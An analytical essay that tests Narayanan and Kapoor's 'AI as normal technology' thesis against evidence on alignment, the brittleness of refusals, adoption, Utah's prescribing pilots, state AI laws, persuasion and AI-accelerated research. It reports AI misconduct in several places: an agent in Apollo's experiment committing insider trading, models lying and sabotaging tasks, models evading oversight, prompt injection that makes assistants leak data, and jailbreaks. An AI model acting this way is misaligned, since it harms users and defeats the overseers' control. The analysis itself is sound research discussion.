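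The thesis seems to require AI that follows instructions, though it does not require AI that shares human values. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people's jobs will increasingly consist of specifying tasks for AI systems and overseeing the results. They note that it is hard to state clearly what one wants, as anyone who has outsourced software development knows. But a clear specification is useful only if the system does roughly what is specified.

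"AI as Normal Technology" makes the same assumption in its story of the robot that might steal paperclips, where it says such behaviour would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". Shutting the robot down is control, but redesigning it to do what its owner meant is intent alignment, and without that the owner would have no usable robot.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer, because they do not predict that every redesign will succeed. They describe the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably as a major barrier to useful agents. They also discuss agents that learn to maximise a single objective over a long period, a design notorious for producing misalignment. In open-ended real-world settings, they expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". If developers cannot make agents follow instructions, organisations won't use them much, and if developers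 can, the agents will do as people ask. This argument works well for systems that are plainly useless or plainly obedient, but it does not cover a system that is obedient enough to sell and occasionally does something its owner would never have allowed.

The premise that AI systems must earn trust in minor tasks depends on a different claim, about how a system's behaviour generalises. It assumes that if a system has a serious fault, the fault will show while the stakes are low. Nicholas Decker's *AI Alignment is the Default* describes a similar process, in which people will test AI systems, see how they perform and patch particular problems. Decker sees this as a reason to expect alignment by default, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see it as how organisations adopt technology. In both cases, the process works only if the tests reveal the problems.

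On Martin's scale, that assumption holds comfortably up to level 3. From level 4, good results in small tasks are weak evidence about large ones. Past level 7, Martin assumes such a sudden, large increase in AI's strategic awareness that earlier tests are no guide at all. Where current models belong on the scale is still open to dispute. Researchers have caught advanced models lying and sabotaging tasks, but CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cautions that many of the most worrying examples come from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour.

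Besides watching how a model behaves, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest examining its internal workings, which Martin places at level 6. But Martin's techniques are meant to produce a system with the right aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want to detect a bad system before it does damage. Detection is easier because a developer can withdraw a deceptive model without knowing how to fix it. However, a developer who had to withdraw every model would have nothing to sell, so at some point the thesis also requires a way to fix them.

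Narayanan and Kapoor would use AI judges to check other AI, which requires a smaller assumption about alignment. A judge has to be honest about only one kind of question, and its developer can test it on cases where the right answer is already known.

The requirement grows as the work becomes harder to judge. To check a change to a hospital's payment software, the judge must understand the change well enough to spot a hidden flaw, and a simple system may not be able to do that. Garriga-Alonso suggests using each aligned model to help supervise and align its successor, and Martin's level 5 uses aligned AI to research better oversight. If Narayanan and Kapoor's judges had to improve in this way, control would depend on expert alignment at every step. They could avoid this by relying more on people, fixed spending limits and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification),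 but they would then have to automate less, or automate only tasks that such methods can check.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect refusal to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less confident in harm refusal. They call it "extremely brittle" and argue that the brittleness is inherent and unlikely to be fixable, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

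Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is an attacker who uses AI to send phishing emails to the staff of a large company. The attacker's program collects personal information from social media, picks out people who have revealed a lot about themselves, has a model write each of them a tailored message, and uses the passwords it harvests to exploit their accounts. They say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and only the attacker's program contains that plan. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

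They had used the example a year earlier in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) to explain why the text of a phishing email doesn't reveal its purpose. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write any phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. They applied the same reasoning to biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work. Someone spreading disinformation could likewise ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

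A model could judge its users' intentions better if it knew more about them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this remedy because it would give the model extensive access to personal information, which violates the principle of least privilege and creates new opportunities for data theft. They do allow exceptions to their argument. For example, they think it important that models refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

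The phishing example supports a narrower conclusion than "inherently brittle". It explains why a model may fail to recognise a harmful request that looks innocent, but not why an attacker can use a specially worded prompt (a jailbreak) or retraining to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Yet some of the research that the Knight essay cites as evidence of brittleness is about retraining. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor kept these problems apart, describing jailbreaks as "potentially fixable" and the lack of context as more fundamental.

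Some steps of the attack are also more suspicious than others. Anyone may need a persuasive email, but hardly anyone except an authorized security tester has a good reason to log in to other people's accounts with harvested passwords. If a single AI agent carried out the whole attack, it would also have access to much of the plan that was previously held only in the attacker's program. The attacker could split the job between several models or invent a cover story, but this takes extra work and may fail. The argument from missing context is therefore weaker when AI carries out the whole attack than when a person uses it for one step.

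Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures do belong in the model, and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, accepting that alignment creates friction for casual attackers. They also point out that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of past queries from one account, which is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer.

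### Obedience without reliable refusal

Narayanan and Kapoor do not combine their accounts of useful AI and of refusal, but doing so takes only one step of interpretation. If developers can make AI systems carry out people's intentions well enough to be worth buying, but cannot make them reliably refuse harmful intentions, the systems will tend to obey whoever operates them.

An experiment that Garriga-Alonso uses as evidence for intent alignment illustrates this. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, set up a simulated trading firm with a ChatGPT-powered agent. Colleagues told the agent about a coming merger, warned it about insider trading, and stressed that everyone was counting on it. The agent took the risk and bought shares illegally. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had correctly inferred what its managers wanted. The rate of insider trading fell to nearly 0%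 when the researchers strongly discouraged it in the agent's instructions, and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The model followed its instructions closely, so whether it broke the law depended on who wrote them.

The experiment used an early model, but in March 2026 Barak described a similar combination in newer models, which complied better with their developers' specifications but were still not fully robust against people trying to subvert them.

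*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the resulting danger, that malicious actors might obtain powerful AI aligned to them, the "bad principal problem". A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The proposed solutions include limiting access to large computing clusters and to the most powerful open models, the kind of restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Martin concludes from his scale that the easier alignment turns out to be, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from misuse. This is because the danger that people will misuse an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align.

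The usual term, "unaligned", obscures this. In their article with Lazar, Narayanan and Kapoor write that society must prepare for "a world in which unaligned models exist", because attackers will train their own models or modify existing ones. They say that a scammer or terrorist group with even a small budget could pay someone to remove the alignment from an open model. But to the attacker, a model that carries out a fraud as asked, without refusing, is very well aligned. A clearer name for what the attacker wants is destructive alignment, which means getting a capable AI system to reliably pursue a harmful aim that its operator has chosen.

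Removing a model's refusals achieves only part of this, because a model that complies may still be unreliable. An attacker who wants an agent to work unsupervised for days faces the same reliability problem as a business. How hard that problem is to overcome has to be measured, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from context does not settle it.

AI systems can also obey people other than their operators. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar warn about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI will read. A malicious email might cause the recipient's AI assistant to hand over personal data. This is a failure of intent alignment, and it probably hurts legitimate users more than criminals, because an office's AI assistant has to read messages from strangers, while a fraudster has more choice about what his model reads.

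In a footnote, the three say they see no reason to think that a rogue AI will ever be more capable than people using AI to do harm. They argue that society will need to prepare for well-funded malicious users first, and since alignment cannot stop those users, they consider it "moot" whether alignment would stop a rogue AI. But the question still matters for a company whose own AI agent is already inside the defences that keep criminals out.

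### Is tested reliability enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor have not answered this exact criticism, but judging by their writings, they would probably say that it confuses alignment with ordinary reliability. A hospital needs to know that its ordering agent orders the right supplies, within a spending limit, under conditions like those of the trial, but not what the agent is really trying to achieve. In their view, safety depends on the setting as well as the model, so an agent that would be dangerous with access to patient records may be acceptable without it. Alignment is more demanding because an aligned system would have to behave well in situations that nobody had tested.

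This reply is convincing for narrow tasks whose mistakes people can quickly reverse. Reliability and alignment are harder to separate in broader tasks. An agent that runs the hospital's entire supply budget for a year will meet shortages, price changes and dishonest suppliers that the trial did not include. Anyone who leaves it in charge is relying on it to pursue the hospital's purposes in untested situations.

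Narayanan and colleagues wrote that alignment will become more important as AI systems gain autonomy and take on more consequential work. They also advised against relying on alignment to prevent catastrophes unless there are "fundamental breakthroughs". If both statements are right, organisations must either keep AI's tasks narrow or surround broader ones with very good checks. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", but expect the risks of doing so to act as "a natural check". That prediction is about how organisations will behave, so no test of a model can confirm it.

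The reply does even less to answer the worry about misuse, because criminals can also make do with tested reliability. A fraudster can try out a model in private, keep the methods that work, and send thousands of messages without caring much if one in ten makes no sense. Like the hospital, he doesn't need a model that shares his values. But an unreliable model might well cause an attack to fail if it has to succeed the first time and the attacker can't rehearse it.

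None of this contradicts the thesis, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect attackers to have models that comply with harmful requests and propose downstream defences for that reason. But it limits the reassurance they can draw from AI's unreliability. If developers make agents dependable enough for hospitals and banks to trust with long, complicated work, attackers who get hold of the same agents and remove their refusals will benefit from much of that dependability too.

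## Do markets and regulators hold back AI that organisations cannot control?

To show how markets and regulators treat AI that works badly, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on hospitals, self-driving cars and social media.

### Hospitals, cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor treat Epic's sepsis tool, which passed its internal tests and then failed in hospitals, as part of a wider pattern. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that safety concerns already strictly limit how fast AI is adopted for consequential decisions, and that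 regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often enforce this limit.

The speed limit did not keep Epic's tool away from patients, but hospitals could find out that it was failing. Their records show which patients developed sepsis and whether the tool gave a warning in time.

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that companies benefit from prioritising safety. Waymo expanded cautiously, volunteered information about its safety, and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as beta testers, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when the essay came out, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much its attitude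 to safety would hurt the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety caused the commercial failures, although four companies are a small sample and the outcome for one of them was still unknown. The history of Cruise supports them, because losing its licence was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo. However, regulators took that licence away. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation in this industry "small but helpful", which seems too modest, because without it Cruise might have kept its cars on the road and its place in the market.

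Narayanan and Kapoor write that social media companies, however, arguably paid too little attention to the safety of their recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI that fills people's feeds. Competition made things worse, as TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor blame regulators' slow response partly on the difficulty of attributing harm. A car crash, by contrast, immediately damages the manufacturer's reputation. Societies have also had over a century to develop standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

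The cases suggest that institutions restrain a technology when people can see the harm and trace it to a product, and when someone has the power to stop it. Regulators can then act firmly. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have no straightforward reason to race each other by neglecting safety. Their argument assumes that a country that regulates the use of AI badly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. They compare this to nuclear power, which provoked a powerful backlash in many countries because people felt its dangers locally. The comparison fits AI in cars and hospitals better than AI agents on the internet, which can cause accidents far from the company that runs them.

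### How fast do organisations hand over work?

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users. A hospital needed meetings, a contract, IT specialists and training to install a sepsis tool. A doctor who wants a language model's opinion can just ask for it, often without the hospital knowing. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 62% of respondents already used AI to help write code. In 2025, the group predicted that none of these figures would ever be lower.

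Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", since people can have access to a capability without using it. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also argue that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

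The figure on thinking models is weaker evidence than it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI removed a real barrier by changing its product, without waiting for millions of people to change their habits.

The two sides disagree less about medicine than their statistics suggest. A doctor at the AI Futures Project describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking a model to check it for problems. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use sensible, because even unreliable AI can be good at catching mistakes. Doctors still make the decisions and are still subject to malpractice suits, professional codes and the rules on medical devices. Widespread use is therefore compatible with the thesis as long as people keep checking the advice.

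Such checks can be uneven. The AI Futures Project notes that lawyers' reliance on ChatGPT usually becomes public only when one of them cites a case that does not exist. A judge or an opponent can catch that mistake by looking up the citation, but poor advice that cites real cases may never be noticed.

More recent figures confirm that many people use AI but most firms use it narrowly. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons because a computer was expensive and a chatbot may be free. In the United States, 62% of people reported using generative AI by May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*.

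Firms were further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, covers US firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Only 18% used AI in at least one business function, although these firms employed 32% of workers. Among the largest firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50% to 60%. Of the adopters, 57% used AI in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it to help people with their tasks. Workers sometimes used AI in firms that had not adopted it, which supports one of the AI Futures Project's points.

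These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of the average firm. They are much weaker evidence of how often an AI agent takes a consequential action that nobody checks first. A firm that uses AI only in its IT department is a narrow adopter by this measure, even if an agent there has permission to change every program the firm runs. One such firm could cause serious harm while thousands of others are still using AI to write advertisements. The averages are good evidence about the pace of economic change, but safety also depends on what the boldest adopters do and whether anyone can stop them.

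### Utah's prescribing pilots

Medicine also offers a detailed example of an AI system gaining trust in stages. In October 2026, Utah approved an AI that writes first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month and describes three stages of physician review.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the stages:

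| Stage | Who receives prescriptions | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients, until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027 | Reviews a sample every week |

The company, Nolla Health, has kept the task narrow. Its AI treats only adults, prescribes only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and does not handle severe acne. It uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from a list of approved treatments, so it cannot invent one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

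Utah also made sure that patients could hold someone responsible. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids the company to imply that the state endorses the product.

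If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, a standard statistical rule says the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the next 500 patients also reveal none, the upper limit falls to about 0.5%. That may be good enough for acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill a patient who should never have taken it. Graduated trust works best when early mistakes do little harm, and more dangerous tasks need either far more cases or other protections.

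An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, has somewhat higher stakes. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions but may not start new ones or handle controlled substances. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers then check a sample of about 10%.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that a physician was still approving every renewal and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The State of Utah later shared early data with the board showing that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each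 other. The system generally erred on the side of caution, and the state removed one drug from its list.

The pilots are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Years after language models became good at medical questions, a state is letting one company's AI prescribe skin treatments, a few hundred patients at a time. Officials could impose these conditions because prescribing requires a licence and the company needed an exemption.

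The same exemption shows that regulation slows AI only to the extent that regulators are willing to enforce it. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. Narayanan and Kapoor had named FDA supervision as an example of how regulation slows AI down. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues described institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. Utah is attempting such a reform and has chosen to be cautious so far, but another state could choose differently.

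### AI inside the laboratories

Nolla needed Utah's agreement before its AI could prescribe an acne cream, but an AI laboratory needs no comparable permission to use its newest model on its own code, computers and experiments.

The AI Futures Project considers AI use by laboratories, governments and armed forces to matter most. It argues that concerns about slow diffusion apply much less to laboratories, since they "are not heavily regulated" and their staff are unusually skilled with AI. A laboratory doesn't have to turn a model into a product, find a buyer or train a sceptical workforce. It can start using the model before anyone outside knows it exists. The Project expects this use to speed up AI research, which would make the gap between laboratories and everyone else more dangerous over time.

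Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to regulation fits this case badly. They think regulators are right to focus more on the use of AI than on its development, and they want rules for each sector. But an AI laboratory uses AI to develop AI, so the two can't be separated there. Health regulators oversee AI in medicine and transport regulators oversee it in cars, but no sector regulator oversees the laboratories' research. General laws, such as those against hacking, still apply, but authorities mostly enforce them after something has gone wrong.

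The conditions that helped with cars are also much weaker here. Outsiders cannot see what a laboratory's agents do on its own network, so they may learn of a near miss only if the company tells them. The harm can also spread outside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Market forces provide some protection, because a company bears the losses from its own ruined code and wasted computing time. But it does not bear the full consequences of the risks it creates for others, and waiting puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals are using their best models internally.

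Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that many limits on an AI's power come from outside it, even if it improves itself inside a laboratory. But they wrote in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. They later conceded that there are risks during development and testing, which makes the lack of a regulator harder to dismiss.

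### Three state laws

Three US states have begun to fill the gap. The dates and main duties below come from two 2026 accounts, *New York RAISE Act* by the news site The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers |
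| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. The duty to report incidents is narrower. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that undermines the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It might therefore not cover an agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone.

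Most of what the three laws require is normal regulation by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards. They say that regulators should focus on how AI is used, but they make an exception for transparency, and they call better transparency helpful whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Published frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers all help outsiders see harm and trace its source. Annual audits go further than transparency, but Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing among the ordinary tools that ended races to the bottom in other industries. The laws are unusual because they single out the developers of the most advanced models for what those models might be able to do, whatever sector they are used in.

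The laws are also weaker than the regulation that worked for cars. Cruise's regulators could take its licence away, but these laws do not require a developer to get permission before training a model or using it internally. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer the law covers, because it applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers may worry more about their reputations, but a violation will damage those only if the public finds out about it. Illinois's auditors do not start until 2028, and until then the public must rely largely on what companies report about themselves under these laws.

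## Can people control capable models that may not be aligned?

AI laboratories can run their newest models on their own code and computers without a regulator's permission. Whether people keep control there, or in other consequential uses of AI, depends on how much more capable a model is than the people and tools that check it, and on how it behaves when a check is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions about the capability gap in 2025, and researchers and companies have since published a good deal of evidence about both the gap and model behavior.

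### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at geopolitical forecasting. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning error due to chance that no amount of skill can remove.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives, f, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability of the event is p, the forecaster's average score is:

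p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. The first term is then 0.21, so on average even a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, scores 0.21, and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. Skill reduces only the second term, and Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect predicting that trained people have already made it very small.

However, p depends on what the forecaster can know. A system that read every local newspaper and campaign filing might find that the candidate's chance was really 90%, which would cut the first term to 0.09. Some error that looks irreducible to people could therefore be reducible for a machine that reads more. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, but it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, because forecasters may not have much room to improve.

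The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench* (2025) tests the prediction fairly directly. It gives people and language models the same questions before anyone knows the answers, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, a group of superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions, had an average Brier score of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). The best model in the ranking, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

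Those models are now several generations old, so the gap of 0.02 is a poor guide to the best systems of December 2026. Models could match human forecasters without refuting the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor say only that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. It will be more informative to see whether the models' scores keep improving after that. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, the scores should level off near the superforecasters' scores. If they keep improving at the same rate, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

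### Persuasion

Persuasion matters more for control than forecasting does, because a system that predicted elections slightly better than human forecasters would not gain much power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not outdo trained people at persuasion, but they limit this to persuasion against the listener's own interests. A fair test therefore needs participants who have something to lose.

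Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, ran an experiment in which participants took an online quiz. They earned more for correct answers, so being misled reduced their pay. While they answered, they chatted with a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. When the aim was a wrong answer, the model succeeded about 46% of the time and the people about 35%.

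This result counts against the prediction but does not refute it. The prediction is about trained people, and the human persuaders had an incentive to do well but no training. The sums were also small, and the quiz-takers did not know that following the advice would hurt them. It is harder to persuade people to do something they know is against their interests. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and its successors are far more capable.

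Developers can also train models to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models' statements less accurate. Participants risked nothing by changing their political opinions, so this experiment has the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor identified in earlier ones. The results still suggest that a model's ordinary behaviour may understate how persuasive it could become.

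An employee who oversees an AI agent has some protection that the quiz-takers lacked. He knows that the agent may be wrong or dishonest, and he can ask a colleague. His employer can forbid him to share passwords for any reason and require a second person to approve large payments, as many companies already do to stop human fraudsters. But he may work with the agent for months and get mostly good advice, which will give him less and less reason to question it. The evidence so far is a good argument against any safeguard that depends on one person's judgement while talking with the system.

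### What the mathematics results show

In the autumn of 2026, AI far surpassed human performance in mathematics, long regarded as a summit of human thought. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. A month earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the time needed to solve certain logic problems. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic says one of its internal models found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

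Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there are "relatively few" real-world mental tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. Mathematics is now one of them. They could answer that a person using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is literally what they expect. That answer is becoming less reassuring, because the person's part can shrink to choosing the problem.

The results are weak evidence about forecasting or persuasion. Mathematics has no irreducible error, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on chance, so the argument for a ceiling near human performance never applied to it. For control, it matters which skills are like mathematics and which are like predicting elections. Finding flaws in software is much closer to mathematics, since the flaw is either there or not, and a program can often check the answer at once. Persuasion is probably closer to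 forecasting. An AI system could remain ordinary at political forecasting and still be far better at finding software flaws than the people who secure the computers it runs on.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows that people can rely on the work of a system that outperforms them, without trusting the system, if they have a simple and dependable way to check the result. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. No person could have read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

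Such checks require an exact statement of what counts as success. Mathematicians had one for the Riemann hypothesis, and engineers have one for some critical software, but a hospital that asks an agent to manage its supplies well doesn't have one. Narayanan and Kapoor already list formal verification among their methods of control, and these results make it more valuable but don't extend it to work that nobody can specify in advance.

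### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025, they thought AI research done by AI could bring unbounded speed-ups in methods. They considered a gradual increase in automation more likely than a single turning point, because AI developers already relied heavily on AI.

The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no single moment, but replies that a smooth curve can still rise very fast. It compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The disagreement is therefore about how steep the curve is, and an outside organisation published a measurement of this in November 2026.

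METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure varies with the method:

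| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capability | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

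Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores misleading.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that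 much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions also matter to the thesis, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt as they see AI change, and institutions mostly see released products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when models that Anthropic had not released are included.

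Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

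Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. The report says AI is automating some components while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed its new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International.

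Both assessments could be correct. METR measured how quickly models improved on tasks with clear answers, while Google considered the whole process of research and development. Anthropic and Google may also use AI differently. Neither assessment is fully independent, because Google assessed itself and METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed. AI was probably speeding up progress at one leading laboratory by the autumn of 2026, but outsiders could not tell precisely by how much.

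### A test of open-ended research

Narayanan and Kapoor also helped to test whether AI agents can do research for which no automatic score exists (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The team took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's write-ups. They could judge the work in detail because they had worked for months on the same questions.

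The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, close to the original authors', but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found faults, they mostly added caveats. Both left more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

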